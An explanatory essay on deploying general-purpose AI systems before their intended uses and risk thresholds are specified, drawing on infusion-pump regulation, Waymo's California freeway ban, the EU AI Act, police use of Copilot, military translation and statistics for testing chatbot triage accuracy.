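# Deploying AI systems before their intended uses and risk thresholds are specified

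## What it means to deploy a system before specifying it

Deploying an AI system means giving it to people who use it for real work or in real life, whether they are the public, a customer, or the developer's own staff. Specifying it means writing down what the system is for, which measurable properties it must have for that use, and how much risk of harm is acceptable. Engineers who build aircraft or medical devices normally specify before they deploy, and regulators often require it. Companies that build general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT often release them with no stated use, work out the uses later, or leave the question to the buyer. Police forces and militaries have begun adopting the same systems, and people now publicly dispute whether specification should come first.

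The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, unlike specialised systems, which have one function or domain. Typical tasks include producing text or images and operating a computer. The report also distinguishes models from the systems people use. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access.

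### The ordinary order of work

*Not All Anquan Is the Same*, a paper on a Chinese word that covers both safety and security, gives the standard engineering definition of safety, under which a system is safe if it avoids intolerable harm to people, property, the environment or the mission under its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Nobody can apply this test to a product until someone has specified its intended use and how much harm counts as intolerable.

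The work tends to run in a fixed order. The maker first states the intended task, users and setting. Engineers then look for hazards. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm, and a risk as the probability of that hazard becoming real combined with its severity. The engineers use the hazards to derive the attributes the product must have. Someone sets a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act and below which people may accept the risk. The engineers test the product against all of this before it goes into the field, where the maker keeps monitoring it.

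The US Defense Department's page *System Safety* lists eight elements that apply from the start of a programme until the equipment is scrapped. The seventh is accepting the remaining risk, which comes after engineers have reduced the risk and verified the reduction. Whoever accepts the risk has to document the decision.

### An infusion pump, from statement of use to bedside

An infusion pump pushes fluid, often a drug, into a patient at a controlled rate. In December 2014, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance for pump makers that follows the ordinary order closely enough to serve as a worked example. The guidance is only advice, but FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) is binding. Since 2 February 2026, it has required device makers to follow an international standard that covers design and development and makes risk management mandatory.

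Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a pump for giving heparin, a blood thinner, to adults on hospital wards. It first states the pump's intended use, which covers the setting, the route by which the drug enters the body, any special purpose, and the patients. These choices affect the design. A home pump, for example, has to be designed for users with no clinical training and for damage by children, pets and vermin, which the designers of a ward pump can mostly disregard.

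FDA next names four hazards for the pump system as a whole: errors in delivery, the wrong drug, contamination, and injuries such as burns or electric shock. It then gives several pages of possible causes. If the pump sits much higher than the patient, gravity can drive the drug in too fast. Nurses who see a warning too often stop heeding it. The keypad may suffer from "key bounce" and register one press as two, so that 20 becomes 200. In The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, FDA's Jeffrey Shuren described a woman on heparin who died after key bounce led her to give herself ten times the correct dose.

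Once the engineers have identified the hazards, they can write two kinds of requirements. A system requirement expresses what people want from the pump, such as delivering heparin at the rate the nurse sets. A safety requirement comes from the hazard analysis, such as never counting one key press as two. Khlaaf draws the same distinction for a driverless car. One system requirement is that the car take the correct lane for a turn. One safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if that would force another driver, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

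FDA leaves the manufacturer of an infusion pump to propose how far the flow may stray from the set rate before the pump counts as unsafe. The manufacturer must defend that limit with reference to the drug's therapeutic range, roughly the range between a dose too small to work and one that does harm. An error that is trivial for salt water could be dangerous for heparin, so the limit is meaningless without a stated use.

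The manufacturer then verifies and validates the pump. Verification means checking that it meets its specification, for example by measuring the flow at the lowest, an intermediate and the highest rate, and again as temperature, pressure and the thickness of the fluid change. Validation means checking that it serves its purpose where people use it. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of AI scientists, expresses the difference as two questions, "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" A pump can pass its bench tests but fail on the ward, for example because its screen does not make clear whether the nurse should enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms.

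The manufacturer gathers the results into a safety case, a structured argument, based on test data and analysis, that the pump is acceptably safe for its stated use and setting. FDA advises manufacturers to build the case while they develop the device, partly because fixing a finished design costs more. After the sale, the manufacturer must report any information that reasonably suggests the pump may have contributed to a death or serious injury. If the manufacturer alters the pump, FDA expects that in most cases it will need to make a new submission.

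None of this guarantees a safe pump. FDA's *White Paper* (2010) counted about 56,000 reports of adverse events between 2005 and 2009, and 87 recalls, 14 of them in the most serious class. FDA attributed many of the problems to poor design and engineering. Its 2014 list of hazards, which includes the key-bounce fault, drew on those reports, so part of the specification came from pumps already in use, as is normal even when specification comes first. But the pump had a stated use from the beginning, so anyone could recognise a tenfold dose as a failure.

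### Where general-purpose AI departs from the order

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes six stages of work on a general-purpose system: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, building the model into a system, deployment, and monitoring with updates. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a "base model" with broad abilities and no particular use. Khlaaf points out that the design of such a model determines how it learns but not what it will learn, so even the developer has to test it to find out what it can do.

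Developers do specify some things. In post-training, they alternate between refining the model and testing it until it behaves as they want. Several companies publish a behaviour specification, which sets out how the model should act in various situations. Many also publish an acceptable use policy, a set of rules for the people who use it. These documents can be long and careful, but they govern conduct across all uses at once and seldom name a particular use that the system must be good enough for.

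When a system is deployed before it is specified, its users work out what it is for. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, contrasts this with narrow tools such as predictive policing software. To build one of those, people had to characterise the task and measure it, and questions about safety came up along the way. With a general-purpose model, a new application takes only a prompt, and thinking about safety becomes optional, added to a deployment that is already complete. The paper also argues that better design could not restore the conditions under which narrow tools were built. That claim is more contestable, since a police force can still define its task and test the tool on it before giving it to officers, though deployment no longer requires this.

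Robots are also moving toward deployment before their uses are specified. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) considers machines that might cook a meal, repair a car and care for a relative. For such robots, whether an action is safe depends on circumstances that engineers could once eliminate by design. Turning off a building's electricity is safe during scheduled maintenance and dangerous at other times. An owner who tells a robot to clean the kitchen also expects, without saying so, that it will not mix bleach with ammonia.

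### Four situations under one description

People complain that a system was deployed "without a specification" in at least four different situations. The examples here are invented but ordinary.

- Nobody specifies anything: a police force gives every officer a chatbot "for productivity", and neither the force nor the developer ever records which tasks it is for.
- Somebody specifies only after release: a developer launches an assistant, learns from its logs that many people ask about drug doses, and then writes down how accurate those answers must be.
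- The developer leaves it to the buyer or user: a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model and has to decide for itself what error rate its customers can bear.
- Somebody specifies and then waives: a hospital sets a maximum error rate for software that summarises patients' notes, finds that the software exceeds it, and switches it on anyway to meet a deadline.

Confusing them leads to bad comparisons. The hospital has a written standard, so anyone can see how far its software fell short. The police force has none, so its chatbot has nothing to fall short of and may look better on paper. A waiver also differs from the acceptance of risk in the military's order of work, where an official accepts whatever risk remains after the engineers have finished. A waiver sets aside a requirement the system has not met or a test nobody has run.

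Other suppliers also leave the use of a product to the buyer. A steelmaker does not know which bridge its beams will hold up, but it supplies their strength, and the bridge's engineers can calculate from that. The buyer of a general-purpose AI system gets scores on standard tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem it calls the "evaluation gap". The buyer is left to specify the system's intended use and risk thresholds without the figures that would make this easy.

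These situations can also occur together. For example, a developer may leave a government department to specify the system's use, and the department may write a requirement and then waive it under time pressure.

### Degrees of deployment

A system can be deployed to different degrees, and the question of whether its intended uses and risk thresholds have been specified applies at each one. A developer may first let its own staff use a model, then give access to named partners, then sell a public product through a website or an interface that other companies' software can call. Or it may publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, for anyone to download.

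When a system runs only inside the company that developed it, the developer knows who the users are and could easily state the intended use. Outsiders usually know little about such systems, so they can hardly check whether the developer has done so. When a developer gives named partners access to a model, they can say what they want it for, and a contract can hold them to that use. The developer of a public product can't foresee most of the purposes people will have for it, but it can still monitor how they use the system, change it, or close accounts.

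Releasing downloadable weights removes most of the developer's control. Users can strip out safeguards more easily, and the model may run where no one monitors it. A developer that specifies intended uses and risk thresholds after release can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall the earlier copies. Each wider release therefore needs its own assessment. Tests showing that a model is good enough to help the developer's own programmers don't show that it is good enough for a teenager asking about medication, and tests for either use don't cover someone who has removed the filters.

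### Why the practice is disputed

Critics hold that safety has no meaning apart from a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare general-purpose AI with aircraft. Authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that democratic institutions should decide risk tolerance and the threshold that follows from it, where risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a society or person is willing to bear. Where no public body has done so, AI companies decide it themselves, often implicitly through their policies.

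Many developers defend releasing successive models early, which they call iterative deployment, as a way to learn from real use and give society time to adapt. On this view, no list of uses written beforehand would be complete, and ordinary people will find faults and benefits that no laboratory would have thought to look for.

Both sides can cite the evaluation gap. If pre-release tests poorly predict how a system behaves in use, that may be a reason to learn from careful release, or to hold the system back until its use is narrow enough for tests to be informative. Policymakers face a similar difficulty, since early rules may be useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed to harm.

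Khlaaf proposes a risk assessment for each intended use within a stated operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work safely. She does not ask developers to assess every conceivable task before releasing anything. Much of the disagreement is then about whether a use narrow enough to assess this way would still leave buyers with the general-purpose system they wanted.

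## Intended use, and why general-purpose systems lack one

An intended use is a supplier's statement of the task a system is for, the people who will use it, and the setting. "Helping doctors" is too vague to count. "Summarising hospital discharge letters for family doctors, who still have the original letter in front of them" is close to a real one, because an outside observer at a doctor's surgery could decide which work fell within it. Engineers need about that much detail to know that a missed change of dose matters more than a clumsy sentence, and that the doctor can check the summary against the letter.

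Testers discover what a system can do by trying it, but their results don't establish what anyone supplied it for. A delivery van can carry a patient to hospital, but nobody has fitted it with oxygen or trained its driver in patient care.

A usage policy lists the uses that a developer forbids. A policy that forbids weapons design, fraud and harassment permits summarising discharge letters, writing limericks and calculating the load on a beam, but it gives no basis for setting an acceptable error rate for any of them. Contracts for "any lawful use", which the Pentagon's 2026 orders call for, leave even the list of forbidden uses to the law.

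Foreseeable misuse is use that falls outside the supplier's stated purpose but that the supplier could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. For example, a patient might paste her own discharge letter into a summary tool intended for doctors and stop taking a drug that the summary left out. The supplier should plan for this, but it only counts as misuse if the supplier has stated what the tool is for.

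General-purpose systems lack a stated use partly because developers can finish building one without deciding what it is for. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* describes the result as a technology "with no defined operational scope". A supplier may also have a commercial reason not to state a use, since customers could hold it to any use it states.

### Writing down the conditions

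A full specification covers the conditions of use as well as the task, and engineers record those conditions in the operational design domain. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the car industry, where it covers things like place, weather and time of day. The EU's aviation safety agency now applies it to any AI-based system. A domain lists parameters with their permitted ranges and describes how the parameters constrain one another. For example, a car's speed and turning circle each have a range, but the tightest safe turn depends on the speed. Experts usually find the ranges easier to write down than the constraints between parameters, especially where weather is involved.

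Khlaaf's proposal is to extend the domain from driverless cars to multi-purpose models. Road and weather conditions mean little for a chatbot, so she substitutes five categories:

- the application, such as medicine, law or marketing
- the people involved, from end users to the workers who label training data
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm arises, such as the training data or the user interface
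- protected characteristics, such as race or disability
- the assets an organisation could lose, such as data or money

Assessors choose one application and check it against each of the other categories for hazards that arise from the combination. If a developer sells the same model to hospitals, law firms and advertising agencies, the assessors repeat this for each, because the same fault can have different causes and consequences in each setting.

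One of Khlaaf's sample entries concerns software that looks for skin cancer. The hazard is a training set that under-represents some groups. Using the software on non-white skin triggers the hazard, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. She rates the severity as "critical", the second-worst of four grades, and the frequency as "probable", the second-highest of five, which gives an index of 2B. The team then adds safeguards, recalculating the index after each one, until no undesirable risk remains. Each safeguard becomes a safety requirement.

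This is a sensible way to organise the work, but the skin-cancer software has a single purpose, so the entry doesn't show how well the method would work on a multi-purpose model. The likelihood of a hazard makes up half of the index, but Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate it, which is an unsolved problem for AI systems. A developer can define a domain for a chatbot fairly easily, but will struggle to keep the chatbot inside it. A car can use its map to check whether it is on a motorway, but a chatbot can seldom detect which application it is in. For example, a question about heparin could come from a nurse, a novelist or a frightened relative.

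Christensen and colleagues work in the opposite direction and derive the domain afterwards, from data. They start with records of conditions that somebody has marked as inside or outside the domain. Around each inside record *i* they place a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 as the conditions x become less like it. They combine these into one score:

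α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

A new set of conditions counts as inside if its score reaches a threshold. For example, if two nearby records contribute 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. Any record marked as outside must score below the threshold. If one doesn't, the method shrinks the bells that contribute most to that record's score until it does. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on a real aviation problem.

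This method would support deploying a system first and learning its domain from use only if people could express the relevant conditions as numbers, as they can with altitude or speed. Nobody has a scale for why a person is asking about heparin. Someone must also have judged which records belong inside the domain. Usage logs show what people have used a system for, but someone still has to judge where it worked acceptably.

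### Waymo and the Californian freeways

In November 2026, California barred the robotaxis of Alphabet's Waymo from freeways but let them keep running in cities, which showed the value of a domain with separate parts.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses driverless cars. Its *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* rules, adopted in 2026, require a manufacturer to declare its cars' operational design domain and certify that they can't drive themselves outside it. The manufacturer must also disclose any common conditions in which the cars can't drive reliably, such as fog, black ice or construction zones. A company applying for its first permit must have tested ordinary cars for at least 50,000 miles across the intended domain. To add a new type of road, a new area or new hours, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, it must apply again with an updated safety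 case and at least 25,000 miles of testing. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also announced that the agency can restrict a company's cars by location, speed, weather or fleet size.

On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November the DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway service posed an "imminent hazard". It left the company's permit in place but added a freeway restriction, as Potter (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. City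 service continued, with more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

If the permit had simply covered "driving", the DMV would have had to choose between withdrawing a service that many people used and tolerating cars among road workers. Dividing the domain also kept a good average from hiding poor performance in one part of it. Waymo claims 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over all its rider-only miles. That figure may well be right, but it doesn't show how safely the cars drive in construction zones.

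The declared domain did not prevent the incidents because it included freeways. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after similar failures and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. The DMV complained in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that the November incidents happened after those fixes. The freeway restriction was convenient to draw but doesn't quite match the fault, since the DMV was worried about construction zones and emergency vehicles, and city streets have both. It presumably judged that the danger was greater at freeway speed, which is reasonable, but a domain's usefulness depends on where people have thought to draw its boundaries.

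Developers of general-purpose chatbots can block topics, and some do, but they have no declared list of intended uses, each with its own evidence. A regulator worried about advice on drug doses would therefore first have to establish what the developer supplied the chatbot to do.

### Law that waits for a purpose

Some laws apply only once a maker has stated a purpose. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Article 3 defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from this purpose but could be expected from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

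Many of a company's duties depend on the system's intended purpose. Software for sorting job applicants is "high-risk", so a company that sells it must manage its risks, document it and provide for human oversight. Those duties don't arise if the company uses the same model in a recipe app.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, contained no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted systems by purpose, and a model without one had no obvious place. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and the final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Developers must document these models and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic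 operations. Because general-purpose models have no set purpose, legislators regulated them by size and ability, which a developer can measure before anyone has found a use for the model.

Under Article 25, if a company or public body changes the purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk, it legally becomes the system's provider and takes on a provider's duties. This could happen to a small recruitment agency that uses a chatbot to rank applicants. The original provider must help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A provider can therefore use one sentence of exclusion to leave most of the work to the customer, who knows least about the model. The article is also hard to apply to general-purpose systems, because a buyer could argue that it has not changed the purpose of a product sold for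 any use.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act as adopted set August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

Under American law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and FDA infers that intention mainly from the maker's labels, advertisements and other statements. A company that sells a program "to detect heart failure" therefore needs to satisfy FDA, while one that sells a chatbot for general information usually doesn't, even if thousands of people describe symptoms of heart failure to it every day. Gary Weissman and colleagues reported in 2025 that two general-purpose models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, readily gave the kind of clinical advice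 that would make a purpose-built program a device, although FDA had authorised neither for that use.

FDA's January 2026 guidance loosened the rules for companies that state a medical use for their software. The agency no longer intends to enforce its device rules against a program for doctors that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the agency's other conditions. The guidance does little about companies that state no intended use, and basing the rules on companies' claims gives them a reason not to state one.

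### A test in police forces

Intended use is hard to specify in policing because different people may use the same document for different purposes. An officer may have a chatbot summarise an incident report, which seems like clerical work, but a supervisor may then use the summary to decide whether a child needs protection. Many official frameworks ask for extra care in "high-stakes" uses. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that the stakes depend on where an output goes inside the organisation, so nobody can judge them from the task alone. If that is right, a police force that states an intended use has to name the later readers of the output as well as the officer who asked for it.

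According to the paper, a force probably could not then test the system. People can count a facial recognition tool's errors, but a summary can mislead through what it leaves out even if every sentence is true, and most tasks like summarizing have no agreed standard of success. The paper adds that findings from one setting carry over poorly to the next, and that experts evaluating a system have no settled criteria to apply.

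Stating an intended use removes some of the difficulty of testing a system. A police force that wants summaries of domestic incidents could list the facts each one must contain, such as injuries, weapons, previous calls and children in the house, and count how often the system omits one. This test would miss some problems. A model might call one ethnic group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed", which people would notice only by reading many outputs carefully. But even a partial test is much better than what the force had before it specified the task.

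The strength of the paper's argument against relying on human review also depends on the use. The paper argues that to find a mistake in an analysis, the reviewer must already know or work out the right analysis, so the system has saved no time. This is persuasive for an intelligence report drawn from hundreds of documents, but less so for an officer checking a summary of an incident she attended, because she knows what happened and can read the summary faster than she could write it.

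The paper recommends that police forces prefer narrow tools where they exist, and pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have produced methods and findings specific to policing. An independent body with legal authority would decide when there was enough evidence. The pause is in some tension with the paper's view that each deployment must generate its own evidence under operational conditions. A force could avoid this conflict by running the system alongside its existing process for some months, with nobody acting on the output, but it would first have to choose a task for the system.

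In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised on whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a football match at Aston Villa, in Birmingham. The force's 24 October report to the local safety advisory group, a panel that advises on public events, cited a November 2023 match against West Ham United as Maccabi's most recent in Britain. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, confirmed in a letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, that no such match had taken place. A member of the force told his inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. The chief constable had told the inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI. He later admitted to the MPs that it had (Al-Monitor, 2026).

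The importance of the invented match is easy to overstate. The advisory group had already recommended on 16 October, eight days before the report that mentioned the match, that no away fans should get tickets. Cooke, whose findings were preliminary, blamed confirmation bias, and several of the other errors he listed look like ordinary human exaggeration. For example, the report claimed that the Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told Cooke the number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a different match in Paris. However, the group's chair meant to rely on the 24 October report for a fresh decision. The MPs also later went further than Cooke. In a passage quoted by This is The Coast, a local radio site, they wrote that, according to confidential evidence, some of the key claims about Amsterdam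 came from a Copilot query.

According to Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, the force was considering the use of AI at the time but had not yet authorised it, so there was no intended use for the search to violate. A written one might not have stopped the search, because an officer who uses an unauthorised tool may also ignore a document about authorised ones. The force's own intelligence unit was the stronger safeguard, but Cooke found that some of the material in the report had never passed through it. A written use would have helped mainly by showing colleagues what to ask about. If the force had approved Copilot for drafting letters and ruled it out as a source of facts, colleagues would have routinely asked where the match came from.

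### Can anyone list the uses in advance?

The main objection to requiring developers to specify intended uses before deployment is that no one can list the uses of a general-purpose technology beforehand, because people discover them later. Paul Scharre, a writer on military technology, compares AI with electricity, computers and the internal combustion engine rather than with discrete technologies such as railways. Nobody asked the first power companies to specify what electricity was for. An early list would have included lighting but left out most later uses, and a regulator who enforced it would have done great harm. The way people came to use ChatGPT gives the objection some support.

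In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) quote Scharre's comparison with approval but draw a different conclusion. If AI is like electricity, they argue, it makes little sense to ask whether AI is acceptable in medicine or the military, and people should ask about particular systems and what those systems are for. Electrical safety works roughly this way. No one certifies electricity for hospitals, but the maker of a ventilator has to show that the ventilator is safe there.

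Even if the developer of a general-purpose model can't list everyone's uses, a deployer can specify its own. A police force doesn't need to know what novelists do with Copilot, only which tasks it will ask its own officers to do with it, and it can find that out by asking them. I think this fully answers the objection that uses are too hard to predict, for organisations that buy a system for a purpose. If such a buyer can't name a single task, the reason is something other than the difficulty of prediction.

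A deployer can state a narrow use for a general-purpose model, but it doesn't control the model itself. A police force that wraps such a model in an "incident summary" tool still inherits the model's tendencies, so *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* would treat the tool as general-purpose however narrow it looks. If the paper means that stating a narrow use achieves nothing, it goes too far, since the force can at least test the tool on incident summaries. But the paper is right that the label alone is no evidence that the tool suits that use, and that earlier test results may no longer hold after the developer updates the model.

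The other is the consumer product. When someone uses a chatbot at home, there is no hospital or police force between the developer and the user, so the developer is also the deployer and the objection applies in full. California's procedure for driverless cars suggests a partial answer. A company declares only the roads its cars can handle now, and applies to add others after testing them. A chatbot developer could likewise state the uses for which it has evidence, allow other uses without supporting them, and extend the list as it learns from its logs. People would still ask about everything else, and the chatbot would usually answer, whereas a driverless car does not drive beyond its mapped area.

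## Required attributes and how they are tested

A required attribute is a measurable property that a system must have to do its stated job safely. Khlaaf and Myers West list the usual ones for safety-critical systems, which include functionality, reliability, robustness, availability and security. Functionality is whether the system can perform the task at all, and reliability is how consistently it does so under the stated conditions. Robustness is how well it performs when the input is poor or unusual. Availability is the share of the time it is ready when needed. Security is its resistance to people who want to make it fail or leak information. Engineers can't set a required level for any of these until they know what job the system will do.

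### One model, two jobs

Suppose a military headquarters licenses one language model for two offices. The administrative office uses it to draft memos from a writer's notes, and the writer reads each draft before sending it. The intelligence office uses it to translate intercepted Arabic phone calls for analysts who don't speak Arabic.

| Attribute | Drafting memos | Translating intercepted calls |
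|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Turn notes into a memo in the office's format without adding facts | Preserve names, places, times and negations, and mark passages that are inaudible |
| Reliability | Several bad drafts in a hundred may be tolerable, because the writer corrects them | Serious errors must be very rare, because the analyst can't see them |
| Robustness | Cope with typing errors and office abbreviations | Cope with static, dialect, slang and people talking over each other |
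| Availability | Staff can write their own memos during an outage | Calls pile up during an outage, perhaps in the middle of an operation |
| Security | Keep the notes from outsiders | Keep the calls from outsiders, and withstand speakers who suspect that someone is listening and try to mislead the software |

The office can derive the requirement for translation by asking how a bad translation could hurt someone. The model might drop a "not", or turn a common surname into that of a wanted man, and soldiers might then raid the wrong house. The office could guard against this by having a human linguist retranslate any call before anyone acts on it. It could then tolerate more false alarms, since the linguist will catch them. But this doesn't help when the model renders a threatening call as small talk, because nobody rechecks a call that looks harmless. The office therefore needs a loose limit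 for false alarms and a strict one for missed threats, rather than a single "accuracy" figure that combines the two.

Khlaaf and Myers West cite press reports that the Israeli military has used general-purpose models on intercepted communications in Gaza to help identify targets, and that the models produced faulty transcriptions and translations. They also warn that errors accumulate when one system's output feeds the next. For example, if software transcribes, translates and summarises a sentence, each step is correct 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the analyst gets a correct summary only about 86 percent of the time.

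### Benchmarks, red teams and validation

Khlaaf and Myers West also point to evidence that such models are inaccurate in Arabic. On written tests, that evidence is out of date. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) reports that a GPT-6 model scored 98 percent on a set of medical questions in Arabic, the same as in English. Such a set is a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with an agreed scoring method, used to compare models.

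The score is good news for the intelligence office, but it doesn't validate the model for the office's work. The exam questions are typed, tidy and formal, while the intercepted calls are spoken, often in dialect, over a bad line. The benchmark's makers also chose what counts as an error, and they had no reason to treat a missed threat as worse than a false alarm. If the office had included a required score in its specification, the test would at least verify whether the model met that requirement. The office would still need to show that people and models that do well on the exam questions also translate calls well.

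Red-teaming has a different weakness. In AI, the term usually means that testers try to provoke a model into harmful output, and the developer uses what they find to improve its safeguards. In cybersecurity, where the term is older, it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the AI version is closest to what engineers call stress-testing, which probes the edges of a system's specification. Stress-testing is useful, but it is a form of verification. Red-teamers also choose inputs that they expect to cause trouble, so they can show that a failure is possible but not how often it will occur among ordinary calls. If they find no failures, the reason may be that they didn't think of the right inputs, rather than that the model is safe.

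Khlaaf and Myers West draw a comparison with aircraft certification, where the requirements depend on where and how the aircraft will fly. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a model's scores on puzzles and assorted tasks can't establish that it is fit for gathering intelligence or selecting targets.

People who run broad evaluations can reasonably reply that some dangers are common to many uses. If a model can help a novice break into a computer network, that matters whether a customer bought it for memos or for translation, so it makes sense for the developer to test for the ability once, before anyone buys. Several developers have policies built on this idea, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers risks from advanced capabilities. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability evaluations can be constructive if evaluators apply systematic safety thinking to them, but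 they object to developers offering the results as evidence of safety in particular uses.

Both sides are right about different claims. A broad test that finds a dangerous ability gives every buyer a reason to worry, but if it finds none, the intelligence office still knows nothing about its missed calls. In a rough parallel, aviation authorities certify engines separately from aircraft, but an engine's certificate states its operating limits, and the aircraft still has to pass its own tests with the engine installed.

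### How much a clean test run proves

Suppose the intelligence office does test the model on its own calls, and the model makes no serious error in *n* of them. The office wants to know how high the true error rate *p* could still be. If the calls are independent of one another, the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

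(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without an error, the office can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. A single error among the 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6 percent. The office would need 30,000 error-free trials to say with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01 percent, the limit for the strictest of the safety integrity levels that engineers use to grade protective systems.

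If a linguist needs five minutes to listen to a call and check its translation, checking 30,000 calls takes 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person. The Pentagon's 2026 orders call for new models in 30 days. To gather this much evidence in that time, a unit would have to check 1,000 calls a day. An office that only needs to show an error rate below 1 percent for memos could finish in a week.

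Khlaaf objects to this whole approach because engineers developed failure rates for hardware, whose parts wear out at random, whereas software failures are systematic. The same flaw produces the same failure until someone changes the design, and she argues that measuring random failures won't uncover it. She is right that a failure count doesn't identify the flaw. But the calls still arrive more or less at random. If the model always misreads a certain idiom, it will fail as often as callers use the idiom, and a fair sample of calls will show roughly how often it fails.

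The figure therefore holds only for the stream of calls that the office sampled. If the unit moves to a region with a different dialect, the error rate can change with the same model. If nobody has stated a use, there is no stream to sample. Testers can still collect 30,000 prompts from somewhere, but the 0.01 percent figure will then apply only to those prompts.

A dispute over OpenAI's health chatbot shows how easily testers can go wrong by treating versions of the same case as independent. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported that the chatbot under-triaged 52 percent of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the patient needed. The test involved 960 responses, from 60 written cases in 16 versions each. But Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found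 that only four of the 60 cases had the emergency department as their sole correct answer. The 52 percent was therefore 33 of 64 responses to two asthma cases and two cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Testers learn much less from 16 versions of one asthma patient, differing in details such as race and gender, than they would from 16 patients.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then ran the 60 cases through six newer models, but not ChatGPT Health itself, which wasn't available in their region. The original test had required a single letter from A to D and forbidden clarifying questions. In that format, the models under-triaged the four emergencies in 17 percent of responses. When the same cases were written in the style of a patient's messages and the models could answer freely, the rate was 50 percent. In all of those failures, the models advised seeing a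 doctor the same day, which the graders had to file under "within 24–48 hours". A separate experiment on an asthma case showed the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to give a letter and in all 25 when it could use its own words.

The test's accepted answers were also open to dispute. A physician labelled a sample of the free-text responses without seeing the graders' labels, then looked again at the 15 where the physician's label had differed from both graders' or fallen outside the accepted answers. On all 15, the physician agreed with at least one grader about the model's recommendation, but the physician's own view of the right care matched an accepted answer on only six. These results show that the 52 percent depends heavily on the test's format, though not that ChatGPT Health is safe. A test should use the format that the system's users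 will encounter.

A model update reopens all these questions because the testers sampled the previous version. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three under-triaged some cases and made major safety errors. The paper limits its findings to the tested prompts, configurations, interfaces and dates, and calls for a new evaluation of each version. A buyer can reuse its test cases after an update if the developer hasn't seen them, which saves most of the cost of collecting new ones.

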